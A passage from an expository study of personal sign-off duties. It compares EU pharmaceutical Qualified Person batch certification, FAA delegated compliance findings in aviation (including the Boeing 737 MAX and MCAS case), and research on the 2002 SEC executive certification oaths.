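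The Qualified Person next considers any departures from the approved process, known as deviations. Staff investigate each one, along with any test result that fell outside its limits or was out of line with earlier batches. The investigations must have gone far enough to support a decision on this batch, though some questions may remain open.

The Belgian contractor has its own QP, who signs a confirmation that the packing complied with GMP and with the written agreement between the two companies. A confirmation covers only the steps it names, and the QP who signs it takes responsibility for those steps. The Irish QP may share responsibility with her Belgian colleague or take it all herself. If they share it, they must both formally agree a document that sets out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of a deviation.

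A confirmation resembles the sub-certifications that business units send to a finance chief, but the Belgian QP has legal duties of her own, and an authority, as well as her employer, can take action against her.

Only a QP of a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation can certify a batch, and the certification covers the whole finished batch. The QP records it in a register, which remains available to inspectors for at least five years. The QP certifies, in the one operative sentence of Annex 16's model certificate, that all the manufacturing stages complied fully with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The sentence omits the qualifiers "to my knowledge" and "in all material respects", which protect officers who sign under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

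The company then moves the syringes into saleable stock. People in the industry often call this step release, but the Commission uses "batch release" for the whole process and "quality release" for certification. Until certification, the syringes stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another approved site, behind physical barriers or electronic locks. The QP's notice to the warehouse must be formal and unambiguous. Unlike McDonald before the *Challenger* launch, a QP who refuses to sign doesn't need anyone to pass on her refusal, because the batch can't enter saleable stock until she signs.

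### What the QP may leave to others

Paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16 lists three things that the QP must ensure personally, none of which concerns the medicine itself. The company's manufacturing authorisation must permit the certification, the company must have met any extra duties under national law, and the certification must go into the register.

Paragraph 1.7 adds 21 points, and the QP may delegate the work on all of them to trained staff or outside firms. These points cover almost everything that determines the quality of the batch, including the source of the ingredients, the factory audits, the state of the equipment, the test results and the investigations. A QP could in principle certify the syringes without reading any laboratory results, provided that competent people had read them all. She would still need detailed knowledge of the steps she takes responsibility for, and she would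 remain responsible for ensuring that all 21 points are secured.

The Commission accepts that the QP "will need to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system", the company's whole system for controlling quality, but asks her to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Because the assurance must be "on-going", a good audit five years ago is not enough. "Well founded" sets an objective standard, so a QP who sincerely trusts a careless laboratory fails it. By contrast, clauses 2 and 3 of a finance chief's certificate would still be true if the signer's belief were honest but badly grounded.

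The guidance also describes what assurance consists of. If an outside firm audits a factory, its report has to describe in detail what the auditors examined, and the QP should make sure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing. Before she certifies a batch, she should know the result of any audit that bears critically on its quality. She should also have documentation of the entire supply chain, preferably as a diagram.

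When a medicine is imported, the Qualified Person can test the work she relies on as well as document her reliance. A company may take its laboratory samples at the foreign factory, but it must first compare them with samples taken after import, and must keep analysing some imported batches at random. An inspector at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, added in *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017) that the foreign manufacturer should not know beforehand which batch the importer will pick. Without that knowledge, a factory that sends samples better than the rest of the batch risks discovery each time.

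Annex 16 covers reliance on other people's work more explicitly than the rules for financial officers or aviation engineers do. It separates the tasks a QP may delegate from those she may not, sets a standard for trusting the people who do the delegated tasks, and describes the evidence that meets that standard. Sarbanes-Oxley does not specify whom an officer may rely on, and left the SEC and the courts to work out how much she must check. Annex 16 is guidance on interpreting the law rather than legislation, and it does not specify how often to audit or how many batches to test. The company decides both by assessing the risk, so it could decide that its suppliers need little oversight.

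The approach also assumes that an auditor can tell whether a factory or laboratory works properly by visiting it, reading its procedures and repeating its tests. Separate EU manufacturing rules cover the computerised systems that produce and store much of the evidence.

### A batch that got too warm

The 40,000 syringes spent seven hours on their way to Belgium in an airport warehouse at up to 15 °C because the cold store was full. The laboratory has since run every test in the marketing authorisation, and the batch passed them all.

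Annex 16 requires the QP to consider storage and transport before she certifies a batch. Its section on unexpected deviations lets her approve a batch that departed from the rules. That section refers to the manufacturing process and the testing methods but does not mention storage. However, the Commission treats importation as one of the last stages of manufacture, so a QP would naturally apply the same reasoning to a batch stored in a warehouse that was too warm.

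The batch must meet its registered specifications before the QP can certify it. It seems to, but she should ask which syringes the laboratory tested. Companies may send samples separately from the batch, and the Commission requires samples taken outside the EU to travel under conditions equivalent to the batch's. If these samples went by courier in a refrigerated box, they never got warm, so their results don't show how the seven hours affected the batch. She would then need new samples from the pallets.

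If the laboratory did test warmed syringes and they passed, the result would show that the protein is sound today, but the shelf life on the label may be two years. Warmth can start slow damage that release tests miss, so the QP depends on stability data, which come from storing the medicine for its full shelf life and testing it at intervals. In the most useful study, the company would keep syringes at 25 °C for two days, return them to the refrigerator and test them until they expired. If those syringes still met the specification after two years, seven hours at 15 °C would look harmless. The professional bodies list stability among the subjects on which a QP should recognise the need to consult other experts.

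The company must also investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its cause, for instance by changing its freight firm or booking cold storage in advance. Someone must assess the deviation's effect on quality, safety and efficacy and find it negligible. The QP should consider whether to put syringes from this batch into the continuing stability programme. Because the medicine is biological, she must also bear in mind that departures from the approved process can affect it in unexpected ways.

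She has good grounds to certify if a temperature recorder on the pallets covers the whole journey, the laboratory tested syringes that had been through the warm spell, the stability study goes well beyond seven hours at 15 °C, and the company has dealt with the cause. Even then, the guidance states only that she "may consider" certifying and does not oblige her to sign.

The QP should refuse to certify the batch if the recorder stopped for part of the night, since nobody can say how warm the syringes became, or if the company has never studied warming and is relying only on the passed tests. A third warm shipment through the same airport in a year is hard to call unexpected, and suggests that the company never corrected the cause after the first. A QP who has worked only with tablets may not know enough about proteins to judge the file, in which case she has a professional duty under the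 Code to decline.

A refusal may be temporary, since the syringes stay in quarantine and the QP can look at the batch again if the company produces better data. *Annex 16* does not list a shortage of the medicine or the cost of destroying the batch among the factors for her to consider.

If she certifies the batch, her certificate will have the same wording as one for a batch that stayed cold throughout. She will state that the manufacturing stages were in "full compliance", and the model form has no space to add that the syringes spent a night at 15 °C. The Commission evidently considers those words accurate if a deviation had a negligible effect and was handled properly. A finance chief must also sign rigid wording, but her company can disclose a problem in the report itself. The QP's reasoning stays in the company's files, and a hospital pharmacist who receives the syringes cannot tell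 this batch from any other.

### Who pays the QP

At €30 a syringe, a refusal would cost the Irish company €1.2 million, and the company pays the QP's salary. The law makes her responsible for the batch whatever her relationship with the company, but it also gives her some support against the company. The directive requires the manufacturer to enable her to do her job and to inform the authority immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. A chief executive who dismisses a QP for refusing a batch can therefore expect the regulator to ask about it. But the company does not need permission to replace her, and a new QP may have signed for the batch before an inspector follows up.

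The Code says British QPs have duties to patients and the licensing authorities as well as to their employer. A QP under undue pressure may ask her professional body for confidential advice, preferably after telling her employer, and the body can put her in touch with an experienced colleague. The professional bodies also tell QPs to arrange indemnity insurance. None of this protects a QP's job, but it is more help than Sarbanes-Oxley offers a finance chief.

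Many companies have several QPs, so a manager who dislikes one QP's answer can ask another. Under the Code, QPs who disagree significantly should discuss the matter and take it to senior management if they cannot settle it. Senior managers also answer for the cost of a lost batch, which makes them poor judges of such a dispute. A worried QP may contact her professional body or the authority, but the Code states only that this "may be advisable".

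In the smallest companies, the owner and the QP can be the same person. Under Article 48, a holder of a manufacturing authorisation may act as his own QP if he has the right qualifications. Such a QP has plenty of information but no independence from the owner.

### Distant factories and part-time QPs

A QP may certify medicines from a factory she has never visited. When the revised guidance took effect in April 2016, the British regulator, MHRA, recognised that importers would keep using old audit reports until the next scheduled audit. It also recognised that a company importing ten or more products might not yet have finished the scientific studies needed to justify relying on samples taken abroad. MHRA accepted a plan to finish the studies if the company dealt with the riskiest sites first. This was a sensible way to phase in a new rule, but it meant that some QPs were certifying batches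 before their companies had collected all the evidence for trusting the samples.

The valsartan recalls of 2018 exposed a deeper limit of certification, which can miss an impurity that nobody thought to test for. In July of that year, European regulators recalled blood-pressure medicines whose active substance, valsartan, came from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai. The valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, which most likely first appeared after the company changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Routine tests did not cover NDMA, so a QP who checked every result against the specification would have found nothing wrong. A better-documented chain of reliance would not have helped unless somebody in it had thought about the chemistry of the new process.

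Some QPs work part-time or under contract for several companies. The British regulator's *Maintaining control* (MHRA, 2020) acknowledges that companies still need to supply the market when a part-time or contract QP has other duties or cannot travel. The professional bodies expect a contract QP to spend "sufficient time" on site, to have free access to people and records, and to be told about anything relevant that happens in her absence, but they set no minimum hours or maximum number of clients. A QP who arrives on Friday to certify the week's batches depends on the staff to tell her what went wrong earlier in the week, much as the finance chief depended on the subsidiary's president.

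The new EU directive will make some QPs responsible for more sites. In the Council's compromise text, a central factory's QP also supervises the decentralised sites that make or test a medicine under its control. The QP must audit these sites regularly and visit them from time to time, and the company must provide QP resources in proportion to the number of sites. An authority that suspends a QP does so under every manufacturing authorisation concerned, so the QP cannot carry on working for another client. But suspending a QP who serves six small companies could stop deliveries from all six, and a regulator worried about shortages might hesitate.

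### Sanctions against a QP

The EU lets member states enforce a QP's duties through either administrative measures or a professional code, and allows them to suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. In Britain, the licensing authority can remove a QP's name from a manufacturer's authorisation, and the QP's professional body can strike them off its register. One such body, the Royal Society of Chemistry (2022), can expel a member in a serious case. Losing the right to sign may be worse than a fine for someone whose living depends on it.

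The British Code sets a severe standard of fault. The authorities and professional bodies will treat it as misconduct if a QP "intentionally or unintentionally" certifies a batch without ensuring that the relevant checks took place, or certifies one that does not comply with GMP or the marketing authorisation. Read literally, the second part comes close to strict liability, because a QP would be guilty of misconduct for certifying a non-compliant batch even if she had good reason to rely on a laboratory that had secretly invented its results. A disciplinary panel would probably ask whether her reliance was well founded, since British QPs also follow Annex 16, but the Code contains no explicit defence of good grounds.

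The Code also cites no case in which anybody has used these powers, so it doesn't show how often QPs lose their registration or why. In a related British criminal case, Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a former director of the manufacturer Kappin Ltd, and the company pleaded guilty to falsifying data that supported a medicine's shelf life, according to MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*. The case did not involve a false batch certificate. Vaghjiani received concurrent sentences of eight and seven months, suspended for 18 months. This was the first successful British prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly giving the regulator false data to obtain a marketing authorisation.

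The QP with the warm syringes has to trust the same kind of data that was falsified in that case. If her company had made up its stability study, she could have followed every step of the rule on deviations and still sent patients syringes of weakened medicine. Random testing after import might not have caught the problem, because the syringes would have passed on the day they were tested.

### The American quality unit

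The United States has no QP. American manufacturing regulations give the work to a "quality control unit", which can be a person or a part of the organisation that the company designates. The unit has the authority to approve or reject each batch, and it must review the production and laboratory records before the company releases the batch. Individuals sign those records, and they need suitable education, training or experience. But the regulations do not prescribe a degree for the person who approves the batch, and the company does not have to give the Food and Drug Administration the name of a certifier whom the agency could suspend.

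An American quality unit would do much the same work on the warm syringes, examining the temperature record, asking about stability and deciding whether to reject the batch. The two systems differ when managers overrule a reviewer who wants to reject it. In Europe, the managers need the signature of another QP, who could lose their professional registration. An American company can reorganise its quality unit as it likes, and the regulator may learn of the dispute only when inspectors read the file.

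The American statute that prosecutors used in the *Park* case also covers medicines, so a chief executive could in theory be convicted afterwards over a bad batch he had never heard of. European law requires the Qualified Person to be named in advance, but she is usually an expert some way below the chief executive. She can stop a batch but seldom has the power to get a cold store rebuilt.

The valsartan case gives no reason to prefer either system, since the contaminated tablets reached patients in both Europe and the United States. European regulators clearly trust American testing. Since 2019, for medicines covered by an agreement between the EU and the United States, a QP has not had to repeat tests that the manufacturer has already carried out in the United States, though the QP must still certify the batch.

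## How delegated engineers sign compliance findings in aviation

A Qualified Person signs for the company that makes or imports the medicine. An American engineer who signs a compliance finding for an aircraft is often paid by the manufacturer, but she signs on behalf of the government. Her finding is a formal decision that specific engineering data meet a specific safety rule, and a new airliner needs many such findings. Once the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is satisfied with the whole design, it issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Company staff may sign for the FAA at both stages.

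According to the FAA (2005) rule that set up the present system, the government has used private people to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927. The agency's main reason is a shortage of staff. It cited a congressional audit that found its certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years, and it wanted its own engineers free for the most critical questions. A manufacturer's engineers also tend to know a new design better than visiting officials do.

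Fourteen of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the proposed rule opposed it, including a union that represents FAA inspectors. More than one said the agency should hire inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the programme did not amount to "any type of self-certification" and that approvals by delegated organizations were as good as its own.

### Designees and unit members

Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appoints one person, a designated engineering representative (DER), in a field such as structures, engines or flight testing. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) distinguishes company DERs, who approve data only for their employer, from consultants, who work for any client. Both must follow the same procedures as an FAA engineer doing the same job. A new DER with little experience of the FAA may only recommend approval at first,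 a restriction that lasts at most two years.

A DER applies the FAA's rules but cannot interpret them. She cannot grant an exemption, decide which rules apply to a design, or determine that a condition is unsafe. A company that wants to use unproven technology has to ask the FAA whether a delegate should judge it.

The 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA grants to a company, called the ODA holder. A unit of at least two people inside the company does the FAA's work. Some units can issue design certificates, which the FAA never authorizes an individual to do. The FAA approved the company's procedures and, until Congress changed the law in 2020, largely let the company choose the unit's members. Boeing received its ODA in 2009. A decade later, it had about 1,500 unit members, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff.

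### One finding, from the rule to the signature

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit a new storage cabinet in the cabin of an airliner. Loaded, it weighs 60 kilograms.

The FAA first sets the requirement, a step it does not delegate. One of the rules for emergency landings requires the cabinet to stay attached under a forward load of nine times its weight, or about 5,300 newtons.

Next, the company has to show that the cabinet complies. Its engineers calculate the stress in each bracket and write a test plan. They bolt a cabinet to a section of floor and pull it forward with a hydraulic jack until the load reaches 5,300 newtons. The brackets have to hold for three seconds.

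A structural DER then reviews the work. She needs to know that the tested brackets matched the drawings, that the jack pulled in the right direction, and that the load cell was accurate. She may have watched the test if the FAA project office authorized it. She can ask other engineers to evaluate parts of the data. According to the FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings*, a note on the form may name them, but they must not sign it, and the DER accepts responsibility when she signs.

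The delegated engineer records her finding on FAA Form 8110-3, where she lists every drawing and report with its date and revision, and every paragraph of the regulations that the data satisfy. On an older edition, the FAA's *Statement of Compliance With The Federal Aviation Regulations*, the signer states that the data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply". Like the QP's certificate, this statement makes no allowance for the limits of her knowledge. The form's current title, *Determination of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards* (2020), describes her job better, because the company claims compliance and she decides whether the claim is right.

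She approves only the data, and her approval does not entitle anyone to build the cabinet. Because she is a structural engineer, she adds a note that the approval covers only structural aspects and that someone else must decide whether the panels resist fire. If several DERs sign one form, the list has to show who approved which document.

Finally, the form goes to the FAA, which has decided in advance which approvals to reserve for itself and how closely to be involved in the project. A DER with full authority who declines to approve any of the data must contact the FAA to discuss her concern. The FAA therefore hears about a refusal from the person who refused, which the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch did not.

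A narrow finding is easier to sign honestly than a sweeping one. The structural DER can be more certain about the brackets than any finance chief can be about a set of group accounts. But someone has to check that the findings together show that the aircraft is safe. The FAA can appoint a management DER to run a project, who must ensure that the right specialist has approved each item. She could confirm that the structural and fire forms are both in the file even if nobody had asked whether a bent cabinet would block the exit beside it.

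### Paid by the company, acting for the state

Under the FAA's 2005 rule, designees doing the agency's work are "legally distinct" from their employers and must act independently of them. A unit member at Boeing might spend the morning helping colleagues design a part and the afternoon deciding for the FAA whether a part complies. She receives a single salary for both roles, and the same manager writes her appraisal.

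Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA can also withdraw its approval of her as a unit member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. She can appeal within the agency, but no court will review the decision. The company controls her pay, workload and prospects. A consultant DER has no company manager, but clients who dislike her standards can hire another consultant.

The manufacturer gets a delegate who understands the design and works on site, and the FAA gets an expert it does not have to pay. The delegate's ability to refuse to sign when an aircraft is late depends on how the company treats people who refuse.

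### Declarations in Europe

A firm that designs airliners in the European Union needs a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which examines how the firm assures the quality of its design work. The firm's compliance verification engineers check and sign each compliance document. They must be independent of the person who produced the document, but not of the firm. The firm itself then declares to EASA that it has demonstrated compliance.

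EASA chooses which documents to examine itself. It examines more closely where a design is novel, complex or critical to safety, or where the firm has a poor record. EASA issues the type certificate for a new airliner, and no employee of the manufacturer makes the compliance finding on EASA's behalf.

Under the European arrangement, the engineer works only for the company, and EASA, knowing this, can give her signature less weight. But she has no official standing to invoke when a manager pressures her, whereas an American unit member can reply that she is acting for the FAA.

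The American and European systems differ less in practice than in law. American applicants must also certify to the FAA that they have complied with the rules. A change in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016) let some design approvals rest on the applicant's own showing of compliance, without specific approval by a unit member. The 737 MAX does not show that Europe's method would have worked better, because EASA relied heavily on the FAA's work when it accepted the aircraft in 2017.

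### How MCAS changed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was pitched steeply up, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the controls felt lighter than the rules allowed. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

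The first version of MCAS acted only in extreme high-speed turns, when the plane was at a steep angle to the airflow and under a high g-force. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, engineers removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. It read the angle from a single sensor.

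A broken sensor could now push the plane's nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight, soon after take-off. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

Several groups had reviewed parts of MCAS. The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment covering it to Boeing's own unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told investigators they had not. Boeing had described MCAS to the FAA as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the tail, which made it seem minor.

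The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. In its October 2019 report, the panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that information about it had reached the FAA in fragments. It also found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessment as the design changed, and had not adequately checked its assumptions about how pilots would react. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently, and it saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members.

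Much of this could happen without a dishonest signature. A finding covers only the listed revisions of the listed documents, so an engineer who approves revision A has made no finding about revision C. If a colleague in another department quadruples how far the tail moves, someone has to notice that the change reopens her finding. In the valsartan case, too, a change in the manufacturing process introduced a danger that the routine checks did not cover.

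A single signer for all of MCAS might have helped, because she would have had a reason to ask what happened when the sensor failed. She would still have relied on other people for nearly everything she knew. Boeing's own analysis had already shown that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation. The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that unit members had known about this, and it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Dividing up the review therefore explains why some signers were ignorant, but not why people who knew kept quiet.

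### The survey of Boeing's unit members

In November 2016, during certification of the MAX and before either crash, Boeing surveyed the employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower and made them public in 2019.

The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show that anyone approved data they believed to be wrong. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The second figure matters more than the first because the system depends on people speaking up. If nearly three in ten respondents are afraid to report pressure, a company cannot treat a low number of reports as evidence that pressure is rare.

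Pressure continued after the crashes. In August 2020 the FAA proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on delegates at the South Carolina plant or interfered with their work (FAA, 2020). When the FAA interviewed a small sample of Boeing's unit members the following year, about a third reported pressure or other obstacles to independence.

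### The trial of a man who signed no findings

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, worked on manuals and training and was not one of these delegates. He dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted that group to accept a short computer course instead of simulator sessions, which would have cost its customers far more.

Prosecutors alleged that Forkner discovered in November 2016 that MCAS operated at low speed, and then hid this from the FAA, which left MCAS out of its training report. Their best-known evidence was a message he wrote to a colleague after a simulator session: "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The word "unknowingly" supported the defence's argument that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change. The jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud.

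The trial therefore concerned what one employee had told the FAA about training, and did not settle whether a false compliance finding would be easier to prosecute. Forkner's defence shows why it might be hard. If the engineers who changed MCAS did not tell him, the company's chief technical pilot, a unit member who had approved an earlier revision could plausibly say that nobody had told them either.

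### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act required extensive changes to the ODA programme, formal safety management systems at manufacturers, and updated FAA guidance on how pilots interact with the flight deck.

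The Act restored the FAA's say in who signs. Since January 2022, nobody can join the unit of a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers until the FAA individually approves them. The company still nominates the candidate, and the FAA has 30 days to examine their technical skill, character and enforcement record. The U.S. Code forbids the FAA to hand this decision back to the company. With the FAA's permission, a new member can start work during those 30 days, but if the FAA then rejects her, it must review every decision she has made. The FAA also had to check the qualifications of existing members at companies that make large airliners.

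FAA regulations already required companies to protect their units from interference, and the Act added a personal penalty. A supervisor at a company that makes large airliners now breaks the law by interfering with a unit member's work, and the FAA can fine the supervisor individually. Under the U.S. Code, interference includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes other duties that conflict with the member's FAA work. Shouting at a member clearly qualifies, but politely reminding her every morning that the customer expects the aircraft on Friday probably does not, though she may feel that kind of pressure more often.

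The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) details the procedure and extends it to every ODA holder. Companies must ask all their unit members anonymously each year whether they know of any unreported interference, which in effect makes a survey like Boeing's in 2016 a legal duty for the whole industry. Companies may not forbid unit members to talk to the FAA directly. Changing a member's pay, duties or place of work because she reported a concern also counts as interference.

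Senior managers must also sign an agreement with the FAA that includes the sentence "I (we) will protect ODA UMs from actions that constitute interference", where UMs are unit members. The managers are making a promise about future conduct rather than certifying a fact, but their signatures give the FAA a named executive to call when a unit member complains.

A complaint can take four months to resolve if everyone uses the time allowed. The company must tell its FAA oversight team within two business days, then has 30 days to investigate itself and 15 more to report. The FAA team has 30 days to respond, a separate FAA review team has another 30 to agree or disagree, and the answer may take 15 more days to reach the company. In the meantime, a unit member who refuses to sign the day before a delivery must hold out on her own unless someone at the FAA intervenes.

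Other changes addressed how Boeing had described MCAS. The FAA's *Crosswalk*, an index of its ODA policies, lists a 2023 policy under which companies submit an outline of new and changed systems at the start of a project to amend a type certificate. Under another policy, a design change counts as major if it would materially alter safety-critical information. If these policies had existed in 2016, Boeing could hardly have presented the larger MCAS as a detail. However, they still depend on the company recognizing which information is critical. The index also records that the FAA has assigned its own advisers to engineering and flight-test unit members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney.

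### Pressure under the new rules

In February 2021 the inspector general reported that the structure of Boeing's ODA still did not ensure its personnel were independent enough. The Act had also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA appointed the review panel in January 2023, with members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

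The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the management of its unit, which reduced opportunities for interference. But it also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. Managers can use either without making a threat, so a unit member who gets a slightly smaller raise than her colleagues may never know whether her refusals to sign were the reason, and would struggle to prove it.

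In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, along with ineffective FAA inspections and audits, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The inspector general's October 2024 report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, had reached a similar conclusion about the FAA.

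In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found hundreds of breaches of the quality system at Boeing's factory in Renton and at a supplier in Wichita. It also found that a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply, and that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

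The system worked in one respect, because the member reached an honest decision and the FAA found out about the pressure. But the interference ban had been law for almost three years when that six-month period began, and the FAA proposed the fine 19 months after it ended. The FAA announced penalties against the company but none against the employee, and it did not disclose whether the member had signed. It called the fine the maximum that the law allowed, but the total, for hundreds of violations, was a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX.

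The FAA has since changed how it oversees ODA holders, and its current rules, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), date from October 2025. Under the previous edition, inspectors audited companies at fixed intervals. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), they now plan checks according to risk, over periods of one to four years, and look hardest at companies with unresolved problems or complex powers. They also score each company's culture. If the scores are right, this sends inspectors where problems are most likely, but a company that hides pressure well may get a lighter schedule.

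### Alternating weeks

After the two crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors made the final decision on whether to certify each of these aircraft. Boeing kept its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

Two weeks after proposing the fine, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some of these aircraft. From 29 September 2025, Boeing's unit members and the FAA's inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to observe whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

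In July 2026 the FAA (2026) fully restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for both models, effective on the 20th. In eight months of data, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA had also been raising its cap on 737 MAX production, from 38 a month to 47. The FAA rejected the term "self-certification" in 2005, but headlines still use it.

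Having the FAA and Boeing sign in alternate weeks was a sensible test. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so a large gap between the FAA's findings and Boeing's would have been hard to attribute to anything except the signers. The test gave better evidence than the FAA's unsupported statement in 2005 that delegates' work was as good as its own. But Boeing's signers knew which weeks were theirs and that the company would get its authority back if they did well. The test could not show how they will behave in 2028 when an aircraft is behind schedule and no FAA inspector is signing the following week.

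It also tested only the last signature. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft was built to the approved design and is fit to fly. The first 737 MAX jets matched their approved design, including MCAS, so an inspector who compared them with the drawings would have found nothing wrong with the software. Only another mid-project system change at Boeing will show whether its unit members now make better findings about designs.

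## Whether signing changes what people do

The effect of a signature is hard to separate from other changes because legislatures tend to impose certification duties on everyone at once, just after a scandal and alongside other reforms. Ideally, a researcher would require half of a country's finance chiefs to certify their accounts, excuse the other half, and compare the results. The closest thing to such a trial was in the summer of 2002, when the SEC required some American companies to certify their accounts and briefly left others out.

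### The oaths of August 2002

On 27 June 2002, about a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their 2001 annual reports and 2002 quarterly reports were accurate. Officers who could not do so had to explain why under oath. Most companies had until 14 August, and more than nine in ten of those filed on time. The companies that failed to certify were all bankrupt or already known for accounting trouble.

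Researchers looked for an effect in share prices using event studies. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and call any departure from that pattern on the day of the event an abnormal return. If a share that normally rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent instead rises 2 percent on the day the chief executive certifies, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent.

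In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2002), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem examined 688 companies that faced the August deadline. They found no abnormal market movement when companies certified, and none on 15 August for companies that had not certified. They concluded that certification was a "non-event", most likely because investors already knew which companies' accounts to trust.

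Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found share-price gains among 40 companies that own banks. On the day each company certified, its shares rose an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent more than expected, which could have been chance. But the first two to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2 percent, and those that had yet to certify gained roughly half a percent that day. Hirtle attributes this second gain to investors expecting the rest to follow once two companies had sworn to their accounts. The gain on 31 July and the gain on each company's own certification day add up to 0.85 to 1 percent.

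Hirtle also checked the next 25 largest bank companies, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gain on the same days. This matters because 31 July was the day after Sarbanes-Oxley became law. If investors had been responding only to the Act, the uncovered banks should have risen too, since it would soon apply to them. But much of the estimate rests on a single day, when other news might have favoured the covered banks.

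Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, reported share-price gains for certifying companies, not just banks. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed, which suggests that dealers worried less about trading with someone better informed. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, booked revenue aggressively, or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

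The type of company explains part of the disagreement. Investors learn little from an oath about a company they already trust, so gains at a few companies they doubt may not show up in an average across hundreds of large ones. Banks are hard for outsiders to judge, and Hirtle found larger gains at those with more easily traded assets, more risky lending, or credit ratings that the agencies disagreed on. Also, if the first few oaths led investors to expect the rest, a study that looks only at each company's own certification day will miss most of the effect.

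The rest of the disagreement comes from method. Griffin (2003), in a letter to the SEC enclosing a study with David Lont, objected that Bhattacharya and colleagues had not allowed for earnings announcements on some of the same dates. They had also compared each day with an average that included the days around certification, which makes an effect harder to see. Griffin and Lont measured only the size of price changes, not their direction. They found that prices moved more than usual when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies certified. Large movements show that investors were paying attention, but they are as consistent with confusion about the new rules as with relief. The certificates also varied in quality. By the end of 15 August, only 334 fully met the SEC's requirements, and the rest needed more analysis or information.

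These studies all measure what investors believed, not what officers did. Companies had already published their 2001 annual reports, so the oath could not have made anyone prepare them more carefully. It could have prompted officers to correct the reports before swearing to them, but Griffin and Lont note that no wave of corrections followed. Investors reassured by the oaths could also be wrong, since the fraud at HealthSouth continued after certification became compulsory.

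### Company accounts after 2002

Accounting researchers study conduct by looking for signs that managers have manipulated profits. One method uses accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it received. The machinery group's subsidiary created an accrual when it booked a February sale in December, because the profit appeared before the customer had paid.

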